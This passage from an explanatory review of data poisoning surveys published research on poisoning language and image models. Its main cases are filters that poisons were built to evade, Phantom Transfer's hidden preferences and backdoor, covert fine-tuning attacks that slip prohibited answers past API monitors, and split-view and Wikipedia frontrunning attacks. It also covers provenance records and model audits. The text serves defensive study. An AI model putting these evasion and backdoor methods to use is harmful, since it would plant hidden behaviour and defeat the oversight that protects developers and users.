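A fourth filter, EPIC, removes images whose gradients are isolated from the others during training. It stopped every attack on ResNet-18, but at its milder settings accuracy fell from 89% to 70–74%. Its developers had used a much larger fine-tuning set, where deleting images does less harm.

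The poison budget put the older filters at a disadvantage. Poisons made up 14% of the dataset, while each of the ten classes normally holds 10%, so the altered ships must have outnumbered the clean ones. Nearest neighbours and spectral signatures both rely on clean images outnumbering poisoned ones within a class. In another test with different pretraining data, the nearest-neighbour check generally worked at small budgets and failed as the budget grew.

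The new filter's results are good, but they cover only one pair of classes and pixel changes of 10 to 30 steps. Other tests commonly limit changes to 8 steps, and larger changes may be easier to detect. The filter also needs a network pretrained on trustworthy data, so De Gaspari and colleagues leave training from scratch to future work. Their attacker knew the victim's network and training procedure but did not design the poisons to pass the filter.

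An attacker who can simulate training can usually simulate a published filter too, and then restrict the permitted changes $\mathcal{C}$ in the two-level problem to those the filter would let through. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (2022) that attackers can defeat filters on simple classification tasks. De Gaspari and colleagues argue that a poison cannot work without the shift their filter measures. If they are right, evading the filter would weaken the attack, but establishing this requires testing the filter against an attacker who tries to evade it.

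### How the checks on text work

The simplest check on text counts words. The defender compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset known to be clean and computes, for every word $w$,

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{f_{\text{reference}}(w) + 1/N}$$

where $f$ is the word's share of all words in a dataset and $N$ the size of the reference dataset. The $1/N$ prevents division by zero. Suppose both datasets contain a million words. An invented trigger word that occurs 250 times in the suspect data and never in the reference has a ratio of 250, while a common word that occurs 1,250 times instead of 1,000 has a ratio of 1.25. The defender removes every example containing a word above some threshold, chosen on other clean data to keep false alarms below, say, 5%.

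Inspecting the dataset finds strange triggers but not poisons made of ordinary words. How well it works also depends on the poison's topic. Draganov and colleagues found that 2.2% of the examples in Alpaca, a widely used collection of instructions and answers, mention the United Kingdom, while 0.1% mention turkeys. A few dozen extra mentions of turkeys would stand out much more than the same number of mentions of the United Kingdom.

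Their nearest-neighbour check for text uses a language model to turn each example into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It flags examples that are consistently closer to others in the suspect dataset than to anything in the clean reference. It can find a theme expressed in varied words, but a legitimate new topic missing from the reference will look just as suspicious.

A defender can also ask a language model to judge the data. In the usual two-stage version, the model first reads many examples together and describes any suspicious themes, then checks each example against that description. It can recognise a harmful instruction even if the instruction contains no unusual words. But the method works only if the model identifies the right theme in the first stage and each poisoned example shows that theme in its own text.

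*Paraphrasing* does not require the defender to identify poisoned examples. Another language model rewrites every answer, so the defender needs no detection threshold and discards no examples. This works if the poison depends on exact wording. But if a planted answer is a refusal of a harmless question, a faithful paraphrase will be a refusal too. The defender also has to trust the model that does the rewriting.

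Many developers already use *quality-based data selection* for reasons other than stopping poisoning. A program scores each example on features such as clarity or educational value, and the developer trains only on the best ones. This protects against poisoning only if the poisons are worse written than clean data. It would remove the jumbled text that Bouaziz and colleagues produced with gradient matching.

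### When selection concentrates the poison

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested how well quality selection protects models trained to refuse harmful requests. They mixed 100 poisons with 1,900 examples from Dolly, another public instruction collection, and used a quality scorer called DataMan to remove between 10% and 90% of the mixture. After fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful prompts, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

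Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of the mixture removed 70 of the 100 openly harmful poisons but weakened the attack very little. The remaining 30 still raised the harm score to between 3.9 and 4.3 on the three models, compared with 4.4 to 4.6 with all 100. With six poisons left, the scores fell to between 2.5 and 3.1, fairly close to the 2.3 to 2.7 that models reached after fine-tuning on clean data selected equally strictly.

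Li and colleagues then designed poisons to pass the selection. A language model repeatedly rewrites an example, first to maximise $P(x)$ and then to maximise

$$P(x) - \lambda\,\big[\max(0,\; \tau - Q(x))\big]^2$$

$P(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient of known harmful examples, measured on the model the attacker expects the victim to use. $Q(x)$ is the quality score, $\tau$ is the score the attacker wants to reach, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for scoring below $\tau$. The attack is thus a form of gradient matching with the victim's filter built into the objective. It uses gradients at a fixed model and does not simulate a training run.

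The table shows harm scores when the victim keeps all the data and when it keeps only the top-scoring 10%. The optimised poisons in the table started from harmful examples.

| Model | Clean data: all / top 10% | Openly harmful poisons: all / top 10% | Optimised poisons: all / top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.25 / 1.65 | 4.42 / 1.87 | 2.55 / 3.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.74 / 1.73 | 4.64 / 1.69 | 3.94 / 4.01 |
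| Qwen2-7B | 2.20 / 1.69 | 4.36 / 1.69 | 3.42 / 3.43 |

The strictest selection removed every openly harmful poison but kept at least 91 of the 100 optimised ones. It kept only 200 examples in total, so the optimised poisons' share rose from 5% to about 45%. This probably explains why they had little effect on Llama-2-7B in the full dataset but a large one after selection.

Optimised poisons that started from harmless examples were much less effective. In the full dataset, their harm scores were within about 0.3 points of clean fine-tuning on all three models, and on Qwen2-7B they had no clear effect even after the strictest selection. The dangerous poisons therefore began as harmful text. Li and colleagues report only that rewriting reduced the openly harmful content, so a separate content filter might still catch many of these poisons.

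The poisons made on Llama-2-7B also transferred to other models. They produced harm scores of 2.85 on Qwen2-7B and 4.05 on Llama-3-8B after 90% of the data was removed, and 2.93 on the much larger Llama-2-70B. They also survived filtering by two other quality scorers far better than ordinary poisons did. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly which model or scorer the victim uses. Muhamed and colleagues tested no detectors on the poisons that SAILS selects, so nobody knows how many a filter would remove.

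### Phantom Transfer: a preference hidden in ordinary answers

Another attack leaves the text harmless. In 2025, researchers discovered *subliminal learning*, in which a model that likes owls writes strings of numbers and a second model trained on those numbers comes to like owls as well. The effect almost disappeared when the two models had different origins. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, achieved something similar across model families with normal instructions and answers. Their procedure has four steps:

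1. Instruct a *teacher* model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love a target. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom.
2. Have the teacher answer Alpaca's 52,000 prompts as briefly as possible.
3. Delete every answer in which a list of text patterns or a language-model judge finds a reference to the target or a positive feeling about it.
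4. Fine-tune a *student* model on the remaining answers.

The surviving examples look like data for training a model to give short answers. In the pro-Catholic dataset, for example, the answer to a question about the capital of Spain is "Madrid." The students learned to be brief, but they also picked up the teacher's preference. Draganov and colleagues asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. On average, students named the target in 51% of answers when Gemma wrote the training data, 37% when GPT-4.1 wrote it, and less than 1% when the data was clean.

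The effect appeared in the four main students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B) and in three further models. Of those three, Qwen3-14B chose Reagan 96% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 74% and Gemma-4-12B only 6%. The effect also depends on the target, so an attacker can't count on planting any preference they like. When Draganov and colleagues tried 30 public figures on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, only 11 gained 10 percentage points or more. Marie Curie gained 46 points and Pablo Picasso gained none.

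### What the filters found

Draganov and colleagues tested ordinary filters and *oracle defences*, which are given the attack's method and target. They first confirmed that their filters work on cruder poisons. Both the word count and the language-model judge caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor attack whose trigger is the invented word "BadMagick". An oracle judge also caught every poisoned example in a dataset that gives models a Hitler persona and in another about Israeli dishes. The word count caught all of the Hitler examples but none of the Israeli dish examples.

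The next table shows the results for Phantom Transfer with answers written by Gemma. The success rates are averages over four students and four targets.

| Defence | Share of poisons flagged | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Language-model judge | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
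| Paraphrasing of every answer | Not applicable | 36% |

On clean data, the ordinary word count flagged 3.6% of the examples and the ordinary judge 7.8%. The word count was therefore only slightly better than chance, and the judge flagged a smaller share of the poisons than of the clean examples. By the odds formula, filters like these leave the defender's odds roughly unchanged.

Filtering also left the success rate about the same as with no defence. Success was 56% after random removal and 51% with no removal, so differences of about 5 points are probably chance. Only paraphrasing clearly reduced success, to about two thirds of the original rate. Draganov and colleagues call the effect marginal, but it varied widely. With GPT-4.1 mini as the student, success for Reagan fell to 24%, compared with 78% after random removal, while success for the United Kingdom was higher after paraphrasing.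 They ran each combination only once, so individual figures are uncertain.

Draganov and colleagues also tried activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and a general outlier detector on GPT-4.1 mini. The attack's average success rate stayed between 50% and 63%, against 63% with no defence. These results are weak evidence of how well those methods work, because the methods search for an unusual minority and every example in these datasets was a poison. The researchers also applied them to representations from a general-purpose text model rather than from a model trained on the poison.

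The strongest oracle defence tested was a classifier trained to guess which of five datasets, four poisoned and one clean, an example came from. It was trained on 12,000 examples from each. Its accuracy was about 30% according to the main text and 40% according to the appendix, compared with 20% for random guessing. Training only on the examples it labelled clean stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the attacks on the other three targets still had success rates of 34%, 56% and 36%.

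### How far the result reaches

Draganov and colleagues can't say what the poison consists of. They suggest that models learn the same associations during pretraining, so a teacher's subtle choices of wording and framing point other models towards the same target. But when they shifted the teacher's internal values directly towards the target instead of instructing it, the texts praised the target openly yet usually transferred the preference less well. Without an explanation, it is hard to know what a better filter should measure.

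The attack also requires a large share of the data. It was as strong with 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples as with 4,000 among 10,000, which suggests that its strength depends on the proportion of poisons rather than their number. An attacker who slips a few hundred examples into a large collection would probably achieve nothing. Someone who supplies an entire synthetic dataset could succeed, and a record of which model wrote the answers would then be more useful for detecting the poison than inspecting the answers.

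This dependence on proportion makes the success rates after filtering a harsh test for any filter. Deleting examples from a wholly poisoned dataset makes it smaller, but everything left is still poison. In a mixed dataset, a filter that caught most of the poisons would lower their share and might stop the attack. The low detection rates are better evidence against these filters, because detection rates do not depend on the mixture.

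Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences, but one of them, removing examples at random, serves as a comparison. They did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. They also did not simulate any training or select examples by their effect, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about poisons made that way. It shows that training data can change a model's preferences without any single example revealing this, but not that poisons chosen by simulation would be equally hard to notice.

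Victims might notice a side effect of the poison, which is a lower score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 students scored between 50% and 64% after training on poisoned answers from Gemma, compared with 70% after training on its clean answers. For GPT-4.1 mini, the scores were between 23% and 36%, compared with 56%. But a victim has no clean version of the dataset to train on as a baseline, and training on very short answers may lower the score even without poison.

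### Auditing the trained models

Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version. The teacher rewrote the prompts while told to love Reagan and wrote the answers while told to love Catholicism. The researchers removed overt references to both, and half of the final 50,000 examples were clean. Students named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan. Neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing removed the effect. The reverse combination, with Catholicism as the trigger, worked much worse.

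They then tried three kinds of *model audit*, a search for planted behaviour in the trained model. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another judges the conversation, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Asking the model directly about its preferences worked much better. A language-model judge flagged the pro-Reagan model's answers as suspicious in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged a clean model's answers in 30%. The third method, in which the model completes the start of a statement about loyalties, gave mixed results.

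Direct questions and unfinished statements did substantially worse on the backdoored models, as expected, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will rarely mention it. The success of direct questioning on the simpler attack is also less impressive than it sounds, because the auditors asked about favourites and the planted behaviour was an answer to such questions.

### The limits of judging examples one at a time

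There is a mathematical limit on any filter that judges each example separately. Let $p$ be the probability distribution of single poisons and $q$ that of single clean examples. Then

$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The right-hand side is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. If every poisoned example is just as likely to occur in clean data as among the poisons, no filter can do better than random removal, however capable its judge. The poison can still work, because the information may be in how the examples combine.

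*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that approaches this limit. The attacker is a customer who fine-tunes a model through a commercial service to obtain answers the provider prohibits. Every training example and later exchange looks like an innocuous request with an answer the original model might well have given. The attacker hides the prohibited information in the model's choice among several ordinary answers.

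Davies and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and both passed its dataset screening. Without further monitoring, the fine-tuned models answered 98% to 100% of the prohibited multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers then added monitors that flag individual exchanges that break the provider's rules or seem suspicious. One version still scored 97% to 100% and the other 82% to 87%, while two older attacks that rely on visible codes fell to between 16% and 34%.

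Draganov and colleagues reconstructed both versions with harmless questions and gave an oracle judge a description of the attack, including the code. The judge removed all 1,035 encoded examples of each version and none of the 1,035 clean ones. This is consistent with the results of Davies and colleagues, because the provider in their experiments does not know the code. The test was also fairly easy, because the clean examples were ordinary multiple-choice questions and the judge may have needed to recognise only the unusual format. Still, describing the attack to a judge made almost no difference against Phantom Transfer, which has no known code to look for.

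Comparing many examples at once could reveal more. Given 1,000 examples drawn equally from its five datasets, the classifier that did so poorly as a filter for Phantom Transfer would assign about 400 to the right dataset if its accuracy is 40%. Guessing would get about 200 right, typically give or take 13. The datasets therefore differ measurably overall, even though the classifier is wrong about most individual examples. A victim could use such a difference to reject a dataset without knowing which examples to delete, but would first need samples of the same poison to train the classifier.

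Davies and colleagues did not test detection across many examples, but they showed that an attacker can spread the hidden information over more variations of each answer with little loss of accuracy. This leaves less of a pattern in any small group of examples. For pretraining data, they consider it intractable to examine enough groups of examples together.

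## What can a provenance check establish?

A victim can check the *provenance* of training examples (where they came from, who made them and who changed them) instead of judging their content. A good record can show that the data is exactly what its publisher released, a property called *integrity*, but not that the data is harmless. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint advice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and several foreign agencies, notes that hashes and signatures verify data against its source but do not cover changes made before publication.

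An attacker who tests poisons in simulated training usually plants them before publication. The data then reaches the victim intact, with the poison inside.

### What each record proves

A *cryptographic hash* is a short number that a program computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one letter or pixel in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The publisher records the hash, and the downloader computes it again and compares. A match shows that the downloaded file is identical to the one the publisher hashed, provided that an attacker couldn't change the recorded hash. If the hash is stored on the same server as the file, someone who breaks in can replace both.

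A *digital signature* removes this weakness. The publisher computes a signature $\sigma$ from the hash of the dataset $D$ with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{secret}}\big(H(D)\big), \qquad \text{Verify}_{\text{public}}\big(H(D), \sigma\big) \in \{\text{valid}, \text{invalid}\}$$

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly this data, but not that they checked it or are honest. Connecting the key to a named person or company takes a separate certificate.

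A *dataset manifest* is a list of everything in a dataset, usually with a hash, source and date for each item. If the publisher signs it, a downloader can tell whether anyone has added, removed or replaced an item. This protects only what the publisher hashed. If the manifest lists web addresses without hashing the pages, the pages can change while the signature stays valid.

An *edit history* lists who changed what, and when. To stop anyone from quietly rewriting it, the program that keeps the history can include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

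$$h_k = H(e_k \circ h_{k-1})$$

Here $e_k$ is the $k$-th entry and $\circ$ means joining two texts end to end. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice. The history therefore reliably shows the recorded changes and their order. It doesn't show why someone made them, and it omits changes nobody recorded.

A *generation record* for data written by a language model would list the model and its version, the instructions and prompts, the sampling settings and any later filtering. Whoever ran the model reports all of this. A signature shows who made the report, but not that it is complete.

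### Four cases

Suppose an attacker breaks into a download site and changes 50 answers in an instruction dataset after the publisher recorded its hashes. The altered files no longer match the hashes, so the victim can reject them before training, however innocent the new answers look. For this kind of attack, checking hashes works much better than filtering text, which misses poisons made of ordinary sentences.

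Suppose a publisher distributes a list of web addresses, and one of the domains expires. An attacker buys it and puts a different picture at the old address. The list is unchanged, so its signature is still valid. Only a hash of the original picture, computed before the swap, can reveal the replacement. Domain ownership records may provide a hint, because they show when a domain changed owners.

A contributor who signs their own poisoned data passes every integrity check. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the history correctly names the contributor. The victim gains only accountability, meaning that if someone later discovers the poison, the victim can trace other contributions signed with the same key.

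Finally, suppose a supplier sells answers that a model wrote. The generation record correctly names the model, the prompts and the date, but omits an instruction to love a particular politician, similar to the instruction used in Phantom Transfer. Nothing in the record is false, and all hashes and signatures match. If the model is public and the record includes the sampling settings and seed, the buyer could regenerate the answers, and many would differ without the hidden instruction. But small numerical differences between machines can also change generated text, so a mismatch would justify questioning the supplier but wouldn't prove poisoning.

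| Check | File altered after hashing | Web page replaced | Contributor signs own poison | Hidden instruction omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the content | Detects the change | Detects it if computed before the replacement | No warning | No warning |
| Publisher's signature | Detects the change | No warning if it covers only addresses | No warning, but identifies the key | No warning, but identifies the key |
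| Source or edit history | Shows no entry for the change | May show a new domain owner | Names the contributor | Names the supplier |
| Generation record | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | No warning unless the buyer can repeat the generation |

### Buying part of a dataset

The expired domain is a realistic case. Publishers of large image datasets often distribute only addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, and users download the pictures themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described an attack that exploits this, which they called *split-view poisoning*. They searched ten datasets for addresses on expired domains that anyone could buy, and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year at 2023 prices. That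 is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, which has about 408 million captioned pictures.

Someone who buys a domain can replace its pictures but not the captions in the published list. To test whether replacing pictures was enough for an attack, Carlini and colleagues chose suitable captions for pictures hosted on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. They then put 1,000 poisoned images into their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The poisons made up only 0.00025% of the dataset, but the attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. Because they trained only one model, the result doesn't show how much success varies between training runs. They also didn't test models that learn from text alone.

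A dataset can be vulnerable from the day of its release. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and when it came out, an attacker with $1,000 could already buy domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Old datasets also remain in use. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, logged the requests and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by searching two datasets for domains that had a new owner and now served different images. They found one in the smaller dataset, where the new owner showed advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. They checked only a sample of the domains with changed images, so the search can't rule out a small attack.

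Wikipedia has a different weakness. Many text datasets include its regular snapshots, which a program makes by copying articles in a fixed order. An attacker can predict when the program will reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, and insert false text shortly before. The snapshot keeps the text even if an editor removes it from the article soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning*. They estimated from past edits, without changing any article, that an attacker could get such text into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%. Account bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

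A hash of the snapshot does not protect against this, since the false text is part of what Wikipedia released. The edit history is more useful because it includes the later correction, but the people preparing the dataset have to check it.

### Which fixes the datasets adopted

To defend against attacks that use expired domains, Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers add a SHA-256 hash of every image and that download programs discard images that don't match. At the time, only two of the ten datasets, both collections of faces, had such hashes, and of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

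By the time of the paper's later revision, the publishers of six other datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions (CC3M), had added hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they saw. However, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no cryptographic hashes. Publishers may have changed their practice since that revision.

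Checking hashes also discards many harmless images. Websites resize images, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these changes alters the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. Requiring an exact match would discard the other 1.8 million available images, probably almost all harmless. Comparing *perceptual hashes*, which stay nearly the same when an image is resized, would keep more of them. COYO-700M includes such hashes. However, an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a given perceptual hash.

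Hashes that a publisher adds years later match the pictures as they were when someone computed the hashes, which may be after a domain changed hands. The new hashes can prevent later replacements, but unless the publisher kept the original files, they might certify pictures that had already been replaced.

The proposed fixes for Wikipedia were to copy articles in random order, or to hold each snapshot back and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave about a fifth as many in the snapshot as waiting five minutes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that the foundation adopted either fix.

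All these measures assume that publishers are honest and that someone can recognise a malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues point out that neither condition holds for general web crawls, where there is no trusted original for comparison and no editor corrects the pages.

### Accurate histories can accompany influential edits

An edit that follows the rules can stay on Wikipedia indefinitely. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits to 115 pages by a volunteer group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, who added sourced information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as supermarkets, restaurant chains and politicians. The edits were factual and survived normal review, so they were not an attack. An accurate edit history would record these changes, but it would not establish how they affect a model trained on the pages.

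In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They used MAGIC, a method that calculates metagradients, to estimate how much each passage had helped the model predict text about animal welfare. They did this with five random data orders, and each time the ten most influential passages all came from the volunteers' edits. For unrelated questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten came from those edits, as expected by chance.

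A second experiment measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The original model's perplexity on the volunteers' passages was 11.9. It fell to 8.4 after fine-tuning on those passages and was 12.4 after fine-tuning on the random passages. According to the paper's summary, the test text was held out from training, but according to the methods section, the models were tested on the same two sets of passages they were trained on. Some of the improvement may therefore be memorisation.

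These two experiments also do not show that the volunteers' wording mattered, because any text about animal welfare would probably have helped more than random articles. A third analysis had better controls, pairing each edited passage with another section of the same article and comparing their gradients on an 8-billion-parameter model. The edited passages made up 68% of the five best matches for questions about animal welfare, compared with 52% for other questions. But this analysis measured gradient similarity without training a model on the edits.

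Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models, with an effect only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. This estimate is doubtful because it compares the sizes of pretraining datasets, but they measured the effect in fine-tuning runs where the edits made up half or all of the data. The 125 edits would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining dataset of trillions of tokens. The experiments also measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users. The researchers, who disclose that they belong to animal welfare organisations, leave that question for later work.

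Even the well-supported part of the result matters for provenance, because training on the text changed the model's predictions even though Wikipedia's public history correctly recorded each edit. Such a history lists accounts and changes but doesn't show whether the editors shared a purpose. Brazilek and colleagues had access to the group's own editing records, which someone assembling a dataset normally wouldn't have.

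### Proving which data a model was trained on

Someone who receives a finished model may want to know what data went into it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a *proof-of-training-data* as a procedure that lets a trainer convince an auditor that certain data produced certain weights. The procedure addresses the risk that the trainer is lying, whereas in a poisoning attack the trainer is the victim and is usually honest.

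The trainer gives the auditor a transcript with the data, its order, the training code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals, called *checkpoints*. The auditor could repeat the entire training, but that would take as much computation as the original. So the auditor repeats only a few segments and uses a cheaper test on the others. This test compares the loss on a training example $d$ with the average loss on examples the model has not seen:

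$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \big(\text{average loss on unseen examples}\big) - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

$W$ stands for the weights at a checkpoint. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar new text, and this advantage fades as training continues. On average, $\mathcal{M}$ should therefore be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example. Checkpoints that the trainer invented do not show this pattern.

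The auditor can also estimate how much of the declared data the trainer might have skipped. To do this, the auditor measures the increase in $\mathcal{M}$ between two checkpoints and finds the value below which 10% of the unseen examples fall. Skipped examples should behave like unseen ones, so if the trainer skipped a fifth of the declared examples, those alone would put about 2% of the declared examples below that value. If the auditor finds 2% there, the trainer probably skipped no more than a fifth.

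A dishonest trainer might instead search for a harmless-looking dataset that would lead to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from the data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_n) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

The trainer chooses only the short number $s_{\text{rand}}$, which allows several runs on the same data. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the trainer can't tailor an example to the weights the model will have when it trains on that example. This doesn't protect against poisons like MetaPoison's, which Huang and colleagues designed to work with many starting weights and data orders.

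Choi and colleagues tried the method on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on published checkpoints of other models with up to 1 billion parameters. The new tests used 1% of the training data and added 1.3% to the original training computation, not counting any repeated segments. The tests detected transcripts that joined two different training runs and checkpoints made by averaging other checkpoints.

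Undeclared data is harder to detect because the auditor can't run the memory test on examples they have never seen. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to a single segment. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating it didn't reproduce the reported checkpoint. A modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. Choi and colleagues state that the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, which can require only a few examples, as in PoisonForge. They also call their tests heuristic, meaning they haven't proved that the tests would catch a clever trainer.

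Even a perfect proof that a model was trained on the declared data would not show that the data is clean. A company that unknowingly trains on a poisoned dataset and honestly reports which dataset it used should pass. The auditor would learn which dataset to inspect, but would face the same difficulties as anyone else inspecting it. Dataset owners who plant secret prompts, as in *Winter Soldier*, can show that a model was trained on their data, but not that the data was safe.

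### What official guidance recommends

*AI Data Security* recommends most of the records described above. The US National Security Agency issued it in May 2025 with partners including the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use hashes to detect changes in storage and transit, and to keep a signed history that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. It also advises them to sign the original data and have everyone who revises it sign their revision. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance also warns of attackers who take over expired domains.

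These measures protect integrity. For harmful data, the NSA tells organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material, as far as possible, before accepting it. It also tells them to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that datasets and models are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier who has never noticed the poison can honestly certify this. According to the guidance, *content credentials*, which are signed details of a media file's origin and edits, provide context about the file but don't show whether its content is true.

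The newer advice from NCSC-NZ adds an AI bill of materials, a list of an AI system's components. The agency also tells organisations to store outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and to prefer reputable suppliers. It suggests training several models on different datasets and investigating any that behave differently. This could expose poison that lowers accuracy, but it would probably miss a backdoor unless the test inputs happened to include the trigger.

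NCSC-NZ also expects that fuller records of every change to a dataset since its creation will help identify poisoned data early. That is plausible if someone poisoned the data after it was created, but not if its creator poisoned it from the start.

It is also uncertain how often such records exist for datasets used to fine-tune language models. The counts by Carlini and colleagues cover collections of images and captions. In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to May 2026, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that a lack of transparency about the origins of training data worsens the security risks, and they list provenance and traceability as a direction for future research.

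## Can poisoning be found and traced after training?

An organisation that receives a fine-tuned model may have no usable record of its training data, but it can still examine the model. An auditor can look for planted behaviour without knowing whether there is any, though this usually requires the original model for comparison. Once at least one input is known to make the model fail, an investigator with access to the training data can try to trace the failure to the examples that caused it.

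### Poisons that a task activates

Many audits look for a trigger phrase, but the poisons in *PoisonForge* have none. The attacker picks a type of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and tries to make the model mention a particular entity whenever someone asks for that task. Ordinary users therefore set off the planted behaviour without knowing it.

The benchmark varies the kind of entity (a year, animal, place or name), the number of mentions and the length of the answer. The attacker can plant one fixed string, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as the countries of Central America. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned answers, a second model rated how naturally each mention fit, and the attacker kept the best of up to three attempts.

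The benchmark measures an attack in three ways. The *attack success rate* is the share of answers to the chosen task that contain the entity. *Spillover* is the same share for other tasks, and *utility* is the change in scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. With 10 poisons among 1,000 clean examples, the success rate on the poem task averaged 38.8% over 12 open models and 16 versions of the attack. For eleven models, the rate exceeded 70% with the version that worked best on that model. Spillover averaged 0.47%, and scores on the general tests moved by about one point.

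### Comparing answers before and after fine-tuning

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, developed an audit for this kind of poison. All three had also worked on *PoisonForge*. The audit compares the suspect model with the base model it came from:

1. The auditor collects prompts for many candidate tasks. Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each.
2. The base model continues each prompt by up to 64 tokens.
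3. Both models read this same text, and the auditor records the probabilities that each gives to the possible next tokens at every position.
4. The auditor averages the difference between the two models over each task and keeps the three tasks with the largest averages.
5. Both models write answers for these three tasks. The auditor looks for phrases of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never occur in the base model's.
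6. If such a phrase occurs in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task, the auditor reports the model as poisoned and names the task and the phrase.

The difference in step 4 is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token and $m$ is their average, it is

$$D(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}$$

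where $v$ runs over all tokens. It is 0 if the models agree exactly and about 0.69 if they have no likely token in common. Since both models read the same text, any difference comes from the fine-tuning. But harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the auditor needs steps 5 and 6 to separate poisoning from ordinary learning.

Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 216 poisoned models, 108 from each of two model families. They added 10, 30 or 50 poisons to 1,000 clean examples and varied the task, the kind of entity and the form of the planted text, which was sometimes a whole sentence.

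| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Models with the planted text in at least 60% of answers | 53 | 49 |
| Poisoned task among the three selected | 73 | 81 |
| Poison detected when the auditor already knows the task | 64 | 68 |
| Complete audit names the right task | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

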